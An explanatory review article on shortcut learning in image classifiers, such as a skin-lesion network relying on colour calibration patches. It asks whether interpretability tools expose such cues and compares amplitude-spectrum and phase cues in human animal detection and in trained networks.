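# Do interpretability tools reveal the shortcut cues that classifiers rely on?

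## What a shortcut cue is and how reliance on it can be known

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra" or "benign". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples rather than from a programmer. A network can therefore reach the right labels by relying on something that nobody intended it to use but that happens to accompany the right answer in the examples. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Those who work on interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have built tools for exposing shortcuts, and experiments can check how well those tools work.

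*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes a skin-cancer classifier whose reliance on a shortcut cue could be measured. The researchers trained VGG16, a standard network, to separate malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs from a public archive. Of the 19,298 benign images they retrieved, 8,973 show a coloured oval patch near the lesion, which is a chart for calibrating colour. None of the 2,506 malignant images has one. The classifier correctly identified 99.9% of benign test images with a patch, but only 78.8% after the researchers painted over the patches with artificial skin.

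A cue is a property of the input that carries information about the class. The patch and the lesion's outline and pigmentation are all cues. The patch is also a shortcut cue (many papers write "spurious cue") because it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Inside the network, information about any cue must pass through units, the single neurons or channels that make up each layer, and much interpretability work tries to establish what individual units respond to.

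The task, rather than anything in the pixels, makes the patch an improper cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, formally defines a spurious correlation as any correlation, even a perfect one, between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. Its running example is a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The background is a spurious feature if the task is to identify the kind of bird, but a relevant one if the task is to identify where the bird lives. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do spend their time near water), while others come from how the data was collected, as the one with the calibration charts presumably did. Because statistics alone cannot settle which correlations are legitimate, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*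 (2023) that a human has to make the final judgment.

### Shortcuts as decision rules

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Much of the literature builds on *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which treats a shortcut as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers. Some rules label the training images correctly. Some of those also work on new images from the same source, which is what an ordinary benchmark tests. Fewer still also work on images that differ systematically from the earlier ones. A shortcut is a rule that passes the benchmark but fails on these shifted images, whereas the intended rule works on both.

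"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example with images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can therefore separate them: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small fully connected network learned to use position. It did well on new images with the same layout but performed at chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere. All three rules work on images with the original layout, so high benchmark accuracy is poor evidence of which cue a classifier uses. The same problem arises with photographs of cows, which mostly stand on grass. Classifiers that had seemed to recognize cows well failed when shown one at the beach.

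Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to a story about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, which was surprising given the rat's retina. It turned out that the rats were smelling the paint. Animal psychologists guard against such mistakes with a maxim called Morgan's canon. Geirhos and colleagues adapt it for machine learning, saying that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result.

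A network can settle on a shortcut even when the intended cue is present, because training rewards any feature that discriminates well enough on the data, and some features are easier to extract than others. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used synthetic data to vary how easy a feature was to extract independently of how reliably it predicted the class. In one experiment, each image held a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave some information about the class. A standard network, ResNet-18, tended to rely on the larger object even when the smaller one predicted the class more reliably.

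### Available, preferred, relied on

Three claims about a cue often pass for one another. A cue is *available* if it carries enough information to classify by, whether or not a given model uses it. This is a fact about the images. (Hermann and colleagues use the same word for how easily a network can extract a cue, which is a different thing.) *Cue preference* concerns a model in a contrived situation: it is a matter of which cue decides the answer when two cues point to different classes. *Reliance* is how much the model's answers on ordinary images depend on the cue, and measuring it means changing or removing the cue. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it as a difference of scores:

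Δ = z(image) − z(image with the cue removed)

Here z is the network's score for the class it chose on the intact image. A positive Δ means the cue supported that class, even if the network still chooses it without the cue.

All three can be measured for the skin-cancer classifier. The patch is only partly available as a cue. Every patched lesion in this archive is benign, so a rule based only on the patch could classify those lesions correctly, but it would have little information about the rest. Among images without a patch, 19.5% are malignant, compared with 11.5% in the whole collection.

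To test whether a patch could override the lesion, Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into 361 malignant images, leaving out those in which the patch would have covered part of the lesion. The classifier's answer switched to "benign" in 69.5% of cases, and the share of malignant lesions it caught dropped from 88.6% to 19.1%. To measure how much the classifier relied on patches, they also painted them out of benign images, which switched its answer in 21.1% of cases.

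Nearly four in five of the benign images kept their correct label without the patch, so the classifier did more than detect patches, although the pasting experiment alone might suggest otherwise. But the share of labels that changed, 21.1%, understates the patch's influence, because a label changed only if the estimated probability of malignancy crossed a threshold, which the researchers had set at 0.4. Removing the patch raised that probability in 99.7% of the images, by 0.268 on average, so almost every answer depended on the patch to some degree. The researchers also suspect that the patches tend to accompany the more obviously benign lesions. If so, harder images might have shown heavier reliance.

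Preference and reliance come apart further in a second classifier, which they trained after painting the patches out of the training images.

| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Available: benign / malignant training images with a patch | about 46% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Preferred: malignant images that turn "benign" when a patch goes in | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Relied on: benign images that turn "malignant" when the patch comes out | 21.1% | 0.6% |

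The retrained classifier could not have learned from these images that patches go with benign lesions, and removing a patch hardly affects its answers. Pasting one in still changes a third of its answers on malignant images. The researchers tentatively suggest that patches are now unfamiliar to the network, and networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar input. Whatever the cause, a conflict experiment can show a strong effect from a cue that barely influences the model's ordinary answers. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) caution more generally, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, that a cue may determine the answer in a conflict because it is conspicuous, and that a model may depend heavily on another cue that is overridden there.

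A cue can also be available and go largely unused. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studies a text model that predicts the outcomes of British employment tribunal cases, and identifies 200 three-word phrases that tend to reveal the outcome. A model that saw only those phrases scored 56.07 on macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that averages over the possible outcomes and has a maximum of 100), compared with 62.27 for a model trained on the full text. Masking the phrases at test time lowered the full-text model's score by only 1.42 points. The paper reasonably takes this drop as a sign of reliance, but the reliance is small for a cue that can produce most of the full-text score by itself.

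In a removal experiment, the loss of accuracy reflects how much useful information the edit destroyed as well as how much the model relied on the cue, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. An edit may also leave traces that disturb the network. To check for this, Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over random spots in images without patches, and the predictions changed little. They also painted over the areas that their pasted patches had covered. They saw no drop in the probability of malignancy comparable to the one with the patches, so that drop came from the patches themselves rather than from damage to the image.

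### Changing the input and inspecting the model

All of these experiments are behavioural probes, in which the investigator changes the input and records the effect on the classifier's answer. The change may delete a cue, scramble it, or make it conflict with another, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Such probes work on any classifier, but they can only test cues that someone already suspects and is able to edit.

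Interpretability tools are meant to fill that gap by inspecting the model. A feature visualization is a synthetic image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. An attribution map, or heat map, scores each part of one input by its estimated contribution to the model's answer. Concept tests look in the network's internal activity for a property that a person has named, such as stripes. Other methods break that activity down into features that researchers can try to interpret and switch off.

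Finding a cue inside a model does not establish that the model uses it, just as finding one in the input does not. A common technique is the probe, a small extra classifier that tries to recover some property of the input from a network's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, explains that a successful probe shows only that the information is recoverable, which is a correlation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested the difference in vision transformers, a type of image network, that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, but replacing that activity no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing the activity changed the answer even though probes recovered little from it.

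An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model does when the input changes, and *plausible* if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, because a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst kind. A heat map that covers the lesion but not the patch would reassure a dermatologist even if the classifier relied on the patch.

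In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that the networks with better-looking heat maps were not the ones that had most reduced their reliance on a shortcut. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that went with the class, or a tint over the whole image. Some training methods penalised the network when its heat map strayed from the garment. These methods raised a measure of how much of the map fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class rose by at most 1.6 points. Methods that altered the training images instead of penalising heat maps raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and the clearest improvements came from showing the network the garment without its surroundings.

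A tool therefore has to be judged against evidence from outside the tool, not by how sensible its picture looks. That evidence can come from an intervention, such as removing the patch, or from a planted cue, an artificial shortcut that experimenters add to the training data so that they know the right explanation in advance.

Measured this way, a tool can miss a cue the model relies on, or it can raise a false alarm by pointing to a cue the model does not rely on. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found both errors when testing explanation methods on models with planted cues. Testing for only one of them would be misleading. A tool that highlighted the calibration chart in every photograph would never miss it, but the tool would be worthless because it would give the same result for the original skin-cancer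 classifier and the retrained one. Detecting false alarms requires a model that has been shown not to use the cue.

Missing a cue is a particular risk when a person has to recognise it in a picture. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, note that inspecting heat maps assumes people can see the shortcut, while networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray in which the relevant signs are invisible to the eye. Other cues are visible but not tied to one part of the image. In a public set of lemon photographs, Müller and colleagues found that close-ups went with bad fruit and distant shots with good fruit. Their heat maps highlighted brown patches for the bad lemons and the background for the good ones, which hints at the zoom level but does not identify it.

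### Amplitude and phase

The balance of coarse and fine detail in a photograph is another cue that has no particular place, and describing it takes a little Fourier analysis. Any greyscale image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own spacing and direction. Broad stripes supply the gradual changes in brightness, and narrow ones the fine detail. Two numbers describe each wave. Its amplitude A is the strength of the stripes, and its phase φ is how far they are shifted, which determines where the bright ones fall. The brightness I at a point (x, y) is then

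I(x, y) = Σ A(u, v) · cos(2π(ux + vy) + φ(u, v))

where x and y run from 0 to 1 across and down the picture, and u and v count the cycles that a wave completes in each direction. The full set of amplitudes is the amplitude spectrum. It records how much of each frequency and orientation the image contains, without regard to position: if the whole picture slides sideways and wraps around at the border, every A stays the same and only the phases change. A sharp edge appears where many waves pass from dark to light at the same spot, and the phases are what bring them into step there.

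Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, separated two photographs into amplitudes and phases and built two hybrids, each with the amplitudes of one photograph and the phases of the other. Both hybrids looked like the photograph that had supplied the phases. An image also kept many of its recognisable features when all its amplitudes were set to the same value, but not when all its phases were set to zero. Similarly, a recorded sentence remained intelligible from its phases alone.

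In *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks*, Uelwer, Hoffmann and Harmeling (2021) found that random amplitudes added some cloudy blemishes to an image, while random phases destroyed it. Experimenters use the terms phase noise and phase scrambling for random phase shifts that leave the amplitude spectrum unchanged. These shifts are a useful behavioural probe because they remove the contours, so an observer who can still name the class must not be relying on shape.

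The swap shows what people rely on to recognize a picture, but a network might still classify by the amplitudes if they differ enough between classes. Peter Kovesi's *Amplitude swapping*, a software demonstration of the experiment, notes that amplitude can dominate phase in textures whose amplitudes are concentrated in a few frequencies.

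## Animals in photographs: a spectral cue that people could use but do not

Photographs of animals differ from other photographs in their amplitude spectra, and a simple program can often use this difference to tell them apart. In the early 2000s, some vision scientists proposed that people use it too, at least when they see a photograph only for an instant.

The proposal would help explain why human vision is so fast. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013), in *Animal Detection in Natural Images*, report that 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the viewers' brain activity already differed depending on whether it contained an animal. In later experiments people looked towards whichever of two pictures contained an animal, and their fastest reliable eye movements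 began after about 120 milliseconds. That leaves little time to work out an animal's shape. The amplitude spectrum might be quicker to use because it does not depend on where things are in the picture. The brain is also known to compute something similar, since many cells in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation whatever their phase.

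Antonio Torralba and Aude Oliva showed in 2003 how much information the spectrum holds. They condensed each photograph's power spectrum, which is the square of the amplitudes, to a few numbers. According to Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner (2005), in *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes*, sixteen such numbers per photograph were enough to detect animals with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier model by Oliva and Torralba sorted photographs into eight kinds of scene, such as coasts, forests and streets. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction*, report that the model was right 86% of the time without information about position and 92% with it, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

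Jan Drewes and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the spectrum matter, using about 11,000 photographs, half of them with animals. In *Classification of Natural Scenes using Global Image Statistics* (Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner, 2005), they divided each spectrum into 48 bins (eight orientations in each of six frequency bands). A linear classifier, which multiplies each bin by a fixed weight and adds up the results, was right 70% of the time. They then deleted the bins one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed near 70% until fewer than six bins remained. Two bins, both for vertical orientations in the finest detail, gave 67% by themselves, while the coarsest frequency band gave 50%, no better than guessing. A later classifier in Drewes's doctoral thesis, *Classification of Natural Scenes* (2006), reached 75% from the amplitude spectrum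 alone. The thesis also describes several of the experiments on people below.

The spectrum is therefore an available cue, but the classifiers cannot show whether people use it.

### Scrambling the phases

One way to find out is to keep the amplitudes and disrupt everything else. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, took 700 photographs of animals and 700 of landscapes, plants and rocks from the Corel Photo Library, a large commercial collection. They left out pictures that contained people or were dominated by buildings or streets. In each trial, a picture with an animal and one without appeared side by side for 50 milliseconds, and the observer pressed a button to show which side the animal was on. Thirteen observers did this with colour photographs and thirteen with black-and-white ones. No observer saw the same picture twice,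 so none could rely on remembering it.

Before showing a pair, the researchers added phase noise to both pictures by shifting the phase of each wave by an amount drawn uniformly between −δ and +δ. The limit δ was the same for both pictures and took one of eight values, from 0° (no noise) to 180° (completely random phases).

A short calculation gives the amount of the original picture that survives. If a wave shifts by an angle ε, its correlation with the unshifted wave is cos ε: 1 for no shift, 0 for a quarter of a cycle, and −1 for half a cycle, where light and dark change places. Waves with different frequencies or orientations do not correlate with each other. The correlation between the noisy picture and the original is therefore an average of cos ε over all the waves, in which stronger waves count for more. Since every wave's shift comes from the same range, the expected value is the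 same for all of them, and so for the whole picture:

expected correlation = (1/2δ) ∫ cos ε dε, taken from −δ to +δ, = sin(δ)/δ

Here δ is in radians. For noise of up to ±120°, δ is about 2.09 and its sine is about 0.87, so the correlation is about 0.41. For ±180°, the sine is 0, so the correlation is also 0 and, on average, none of the original arrangement remains.

| Phase noise up to | Expected correlation with the original | Observers' accuracy |
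|---|---|---|
| ±90° | 0.64 | close to 100% |
| ±120° | 0.41 | 75% or better |
| ±180° | 0 | just above 50% |

People coped well with moderate phase noise, and colour improved their accuracy by two or three percentage points. But their accuracy still fell as the noise increased, which counts against the spectral hypothesis. Phase noise leaves the amplitude spectrum unchanged, so an observer who relied only on the spectrum would do equally well at every noise level, perhaps at about the classifiers' 70 to 80%. People did much better than that when the phases were nearly intact and much worse when the phases were random.

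The observers stayed slightly above chance even at ±180°. Wichmann and colleagues point out that a scrambled picture still has faint contours in the directions that dominated the original, and that the observers, who received feedback on their answers, may have learned to use these contours somewhat. But they gained very little from a cue that lets a linear classifier reach 75% accuracy.

Weaker edges do not fully explain the drop. When the waves that form an edge fall out of step, the change from dark to light becomes weaker there, although the contrast of the whole picture stays the same. To check whether this alone caused the drop, the researchers also tested the observers on photographs with intact phases and reduced contrast. The observers were close to guessing at 5% contrast and scored better than 75% above 25% contrast. The researchers then matched each contrast level to the amount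 of phase noise that should weaken edges equally. At matched levels, the observers did better with the faint pictures than with the scrambled ones, so disrupting the image's structure hurt their performance beyond the effect of lost contrast.

The researchers matched the noisy pictures to the comparison pictures only approximately. They used cos(δ/2), the cosine of the average size of the shift, instead of sin(δ)/δ. At ±120° this gives 0.5 rather than 0.41, so the comparison pictures have a little too much contrast, which exaggerates the gap. With the exact formula, 25% contrast corresponds to noise of about ±142°, not ±151°. Correcting this probably does not close the gap, because noise of ±120° already lowered people's scores to somewhere near their score at 25% contrast.

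Animals may also be a hard test for the hypothesis, since they appear in many shapes and settings. Scenes should be easier, because a coast consists largely of horizontal lines and a row of towers largely of vertical ones. Loschky and Larson therefore took 256 photographs from Oliva and Torralba's collection, scrambled them to different degrees, and flashed them to 160 students for 24 milliseconds each. After each picture, a label appeared and the student said whether it fitted. Some students saw only the labels "natural" and "man-made", which the spectrum should be especially useful for distinguishing. Others saw labels for the eight specific categories.

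Sensitivity to the natural/man-made distinction dropped from 0.97 for intact pictures to 0.53 for fully scrambled ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the specific categories, it dropped from 0.93 to 0.62. The students tended to call anything scrambled "natural", and 15 of 16 did so for one picture of a tall building. Loschky and Larson suggest that people associate sharp edges with man-made things, so a picture without them looks natural. When the pictures were heavily scrambled, students could reliably tell apart only two of the 28 possible pairs of categories in both directions: coasts and tall buildings, and open country and tall buildings.

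### Equalising the spectra

Phase scrambling shows that the amplitude spectrum alone is not enough for people to detect animals. They might still use it in ordinary photographs, along with other cues that scrambling removes. Measuring that reliance requires removing the spectral differences between photographs with and without animals, as Nauta and colleagues removed the calibration patches.

In a 2005 experiment, Wichmann and colleagues computed the mean power spectrum of 1,476 photographs and gave every photograph that spectrum. Each picture kept its own phases, and therefore most of its edges and contours, but its spectrum no longer indicated whether it contained an animal. The researchers showed the pictures for between 13 and 167 milliseconds, followed each one immediately with a patch of noise to cut short further processing, and measured how long a picture had to be visible for people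 to reach 75% accuracy. All observers needed 20 to 30 milliseconds, with either the original or the equalised spectra.

Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues (2010) confirmed the result in a longer study, *Animal detection in natural scenes*. They ran two experiments on whether people use the spectral differences between the categories, and found performance to be "essentially independent of the power spectrum". They concluded that people are exceedingly unlikely to use these differences in rapid animal detection.

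Drewes's thesis compares people with the spectral classifier in three ways, and in two of them they looked alike, so one could easily have concluded that people use the spectral cue. When the researchers rotated the photographs, people did better with upright, sideways and upside-down pictures than with diagonal ones. Drewes had expected this from the spectral hypothesis, though the effect was weaker than predicted. People and the classifier also tended to agree on which pictures were easy. *Classification of Natural Scenes* (Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner, 2006) describes an experiment in which people saw the photographs that the classifier had sorted best and worst, and had to react only to animals. They were faster and more accurate on the ones it had sorted best.

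The researchers then equalised the amplitude spectra of these photographs and repeated the test. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance, because the spectrum was all it had, but people did only slightly worse. The strongest evidence against a shared cue was that the photographs people had found easy before were still the easy ones, although the spectral differences that were supposed to make them easy were gone. Without this second test, the earlier results would have looked like good evidence that people and the classifier were using the same cue.

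The classifier and people tended to have difficulty with the same images, but the spectrum did not cause this match. It took an intervention on the spectrum to show that people did not depend on it, even though it was available in the images and predicted which ones they would find hard. Inferring a shared strategy from shared errors could lead to the same mistake, whether the comparison is between people and a program or between two networks.

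### The photographer's blur

Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues suspect that the way photographers work made certain photographs easy for both people and the spectral classifier. People who sell animal pictures to stock libraries usually want the animal to stand out, so they isolate it from its surroundings, for example by focusing sharply on it and letting the background blur. This makes the animal easier for people to spot, and it also changes the power spectrum, because a blurred background has little fine detail. The spectrum and the ease of detection would then be correlated because both depend on how the photographer took the picture. A third experiment in the 2010 study gave results consistent with this explanation.

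Drewes had come across the blur while building a better classifier, which used the position of each frequency and orientation in the picture as well as its strength, and reached almost 78%. Much of the useful information was far from the animal. A classifier could still reach 74 to 75% with the centre of each picture, including the animal, masked out. When Drewes showed people selected parts of the pictures, he found no sign that they were using the same artefact.

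Drewes, Huebner and colleagues explain in *How Natural are Natural Scenes?* that the Corel animal photographs are consistently in focus at the centre but not in the upper part. That fits the earlier finding that two bins of fine detail worked nearly as well as 48. The blur is a shortcut cue, much like the calibration charts in the skin-cancer archive.

The researchers compared the Corel photographs with a newly made set, the Tübingen Natural Image Database. In the Corel pictures, the information that helped the classifier lay mostly in the upper half, with relatively little at the centre. In the Tübingen pictures it lay at the centre and along the lower border, which is a more sensible place to look for an animal. The classifier's overall accuracy was 78% on the Corel photographs and 73% on the new ones, while people's was 89% and 81%. Because people's accuracy fell by 8 points and the classifier's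 by only 5, these totals cannot show that the artefact misled only the classifier. People could have done better on the Corel photographs because professional photographers isolate the animal, making it easier to see, but the new photographs may also have been harder in other ways.

Zhu and colleagues used a set of photographs designed to prevent this problem. Each photograph shows a small animal in a wide expanse of its habitat, so researchers can crop one picture with the animal and one without it from the same scene. This makes the photographer's habits less likely to create differences between the two classes. The average spectra of animal and non-animal images differed by less than 12% of a standard deviation in this set, compared with 33% in the Corel pictures they used. With both sets, people's brain responses to animal and non-animal pictures differed very early, and Zhu and colleagues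 conclude that ultra-fast processing of animal images does not depend on which collection is used.

### Signs of a small influence

Some experiments do find that the amplitude spectrum affects how people categorise scenes. In one that Loschky and Larson discuss, viewers categorised a scene only 15 to 18 milliseconds faster after a brief glimpse of another picture with a similar spectrum, but the advantage was as large when the earlier picture had random phases as when it was intact. In another, adapting to visual noise whose spectrum roughly resembled that of natural or man-made scenes biased how people categorised the scenes that followed.

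These results suggest that the visual system registers something like the amplitude spectrum and that the spectrum can slightly influence a judgement, but they do not show that people can recognise a scene by it. The glimpse experiment also used beaches and cities, almost the same contrast as the coasts and tall buildings that Loschky and Larson's students could still tell apart after scrambling. The effect may not extend to most other pairs of scene types.

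A result from Girard and Koenig-Robert (2011), in *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*, is harder to reconcile with the claim that people do not use the spectral cue. They asked nine people to look as quickly as possible towards whichever of two pictures contained an animal. All the pictures had equalised spectra. Accuracy was 64%, whereas an earlier study with ordinary photographs had reported 90%. If removing the spectral cue caused the whole difference, people would rely on that cue heavily.

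It probably did not. The two studies used different photographs, and Girard and Koenig-Robert's were difficult because many without animals contained another eye-catching object, and the animals could be hard to separate from the background. They also tested a macaque monkey, which allows a fairer comparison because it had seen some of the same photographs with their original spectra in a previous study. The monkey had scored 80% on familiar photographs in that study, and it scored 76% on the equalised versions. Even this four-point drop does not necessarily measure reliance on the spectrum as a cue to the category, because replacing a picture's amplitudes visibly degrades it and, as with any edit, some of the loss may come from the damage.

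*Rapid visual categorization of natural scene contexts with equalized amplitude spectrum* reports a similar mixture for natural and man-made scenes. The paper proposes that the spectrum may help people categorise scenes faster. But when the experimenters gave all the pictures the same average spectrum and then blurred the phases, accuracy hardly changed until the blurring reached 50%, then fell rapidly to chance. People could evidently do the task without spectral differences as long as the phases were not too blurred.

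*How do amplitude spectra influence rapid animal detection?* (2009) offers a way to reconcile these findings. People detect animals less accurately when all pictures have the same amplitudes, but experiments that swapped amplitudes between pictures indicated that people rely partly on the combination of amplitude and phase. The combination could matter because the waves that form an edge need the right relative strengths as well as the right phases, or the edge looks ragged or soft. Equalising the spectra can therefore make an animal's outline harder to see, even for someone who does not use the spectrum itself as a cue.

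## Frequency and phase in trained networks

A network might use the spectral cue, which people hardly use. Most of the early evidence comes from convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across each image. Researchers removed some frequencies from the images and measured the effect on accuracy.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used two collections of tiny photographs, one of house numbers and one of everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They made two altered versions of each. For the first, they deleted all frequencies above a cutoff, which blurs the pictures. For the second, they deleted about a tenth of the frequencies at random, using the same selection for every picture. By their own visual judgement, the objects remained easy to recognise. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on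 all of them. The error rates for everyday objects were:

| Trained on | Tested on originals | Tested on blurred | Tested on randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Blurred | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on blurred pictures made few errors on them, so the low frequencies carry nearly all the information that the task requires. The network trained on the originals still made more than four times as many errors once the high frequencies were removed. Jo and Bengio take this as evidence that networks learn surface statistics instead of concepts. The table doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a sharp cutoff also leaves faint ripples in a picture, which the network had never seen and which may have caused some of the errors. Training on all three versions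 nearly eliminated the difference in errors, though Jo and Bengio suspect that this teaches only a superficial robustness.

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 pictures into a low-frequency part, which looks much like the original, and a high-frequency part, which people can barely see. They show eight pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-frequency part and wrongly from the low-frequency part. Because they selected these eight, the examples don't show how common such pictures are. In another experiment, networks trained only on low-frequency parts classified 62 to 77% of the original test pictures correctly, depending on the cutoff. Networks trained only on high-frequency parts classified at most 20% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of the gap between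 the two groups may come from testing the high-frequency networks on whole pictures, which looked nothing like their training data.

Deleting a frequency removes both its amplitude and its phase, whereas phase noise changes only the phases. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) also tested phase noise in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. People and three networks sorted photographs into 16 categories, with noise that ranged from 0° to 180° in seven steps. People were only slightly more accurate than the networks, both in this test and when all the pictures had equalised power spectra. Their mistakes differed more than their accuracy did. People continued to use all 16 categories about equally often, whereas ResNet-152 increasingly answered "dog" or "bird" whatever the picture showed.

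Phase noise would not have affected a network that relied only on the spectrum, so these networks evidently relied on the phases too. But networks can adapt to such distortions. Those that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of distortion did better than people on that kind, but very poorly on most others.

### Classes recognised from a few frequencies

Average accuracy can hide a cue that matters for only one class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, therefore searched class by class, using ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They deleted one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and measured the increase in the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces. They kept the 5% of frequencies whose deletion raised the loss most, then filtered every test picture to leave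 only those frequencies.

A ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras from these few frequencies. It also labelled 12% of the other pictures "zebra", up from 0.2% before filtering. The figures for container ships were 54% and 19%, but the network recognised no wagons. Wang and colleagues call a small set of frequencies a frequency shortcut if it is enough for the network to recognise a class and also leads the network to assign pictures of other classes to that class.

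Replacing the textures in the training pictures moved the shortcut to a different class. Recognition of filtered zebras fell to 6%, but the network now recognised 98% of filtered Siamese cats and also labelled 55% of all other pictures as Siamese cats. A vision transformer tested on the frequencies selected for that network recognised 82% of the cats and mislabelled 22% of the other pictures.

These tests show that a few frequencies are enough for the network to classify an image, but they don't measure how much it relies on them when the rest of the picture is there. Whether the zebra's frequencies are a shortcut cue is also debatable, since stripes are arguably part of what "zebra" means. The researchers object that the network learned little else about zebras. It confidently labelled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra", and on a new test set of drawings, toys and other renditions,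 it gave that label to only 3% of horses. They count this as a failure because horses are shaped like zebras, but few people would call a horse a zebra either.

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow and can miss those that matter only in combination. For the 1,000 classes of the full ImageNet, it would take an estimated 8,500 hours. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) reduced this to 220 hours. Its method divides the spectrum into large blocks, tries many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and keeps the selections that let the network classify best. It then repeats the search inside those selections with smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05).

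Both convolutional networks and transformers learned frequency shortcuts. These shortcuts could raise accuracy on new test sets that preserved texture but lowered it on sketches and cartoons, so a good score on new photographs does not rule them out. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 found stripes at different orientations for aeroplanes, so each map of selected frequencies shows one set that works, and there may be others.

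### Amplitude first, phase later

Experiments on finished networks cannot show how a network came to use a cue. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small network with one hidden layer of 30 units to distinguish cotton from lace in greyscale patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Throughout training, they tested it on new patches and on hybrids in which cotton and lace patches had exchanged phases. At first it did equally well on both, as a network using only amplitudes would. Later it did worse on the hybrids than on the intact patches, which means that it had begun to use the phases.

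It makes sense statistically that networks learn amplitudes before phases. If a pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere in an image, as is roughly true of textures, the amplitudes determine how strongly each pair of pixels is correlated. The phases affect only relationships among larger groups of pixels, which networks tend to learn later. To find out how much harder these relationships are to learn, Ricci and colleagues constructed artificial data with two classes that differ only in phase.

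The first class is random noise made of N numbers, in which every phase is equally likely. For the second class they take the same kind of noise and change the phase φ of a single frequency to

ψ = φ + ε · sin φ + U

where ε is a constant and U is 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, chosen at random. The sine term makes some phases more common than others. By itself it would also leave a trace in the pairwise correlations, which U removes. That trace depends on twice the phase, and twice U is a whole turn or half a turn equally often, so the contributions cancel. Four times U is always a whole number of turns, so the difference between the classes does survive in relationships among four values at a time.

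Ricci and colleagues then train a single artificial neuron on this data, giving it a fresh example at every step. To separate the classes, its weights must line up with the wave whose phase was altered. With random starting weights, the overlap α between the weights and that wave is about 1/√N. Because the signal involves four values at a time, the useful part of the loss is proportional to α⁴, or about 1/N², and gives almost no indication of how to adjust the weights. They prove that, if all frequencies are equally strong, the neuron learns nothing from far fewer than N³ examples and starts to find the wave with somewhat more than N³. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, N is 256 and N³ is about 17 million.

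The delay between learning amplitudes and learning phases was much shorter in the cotton and lace network. Ricci and colleagues suspected that the shape of natural amplitude spectra, which fall roughly in proportion to 1/frequency in photographs, was helping. They tested this by training networks on two altered versions of the textures, one with every amplitude set to 1 and one with the lace patches given the natural amplitudes of cotton patches. Only the phases could distinguish the classes in either version, yet learning began much sooner with the natural amplitudes. A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The amplitude spectrum can therefore help a network learn from phases even when it carries no information about the class.

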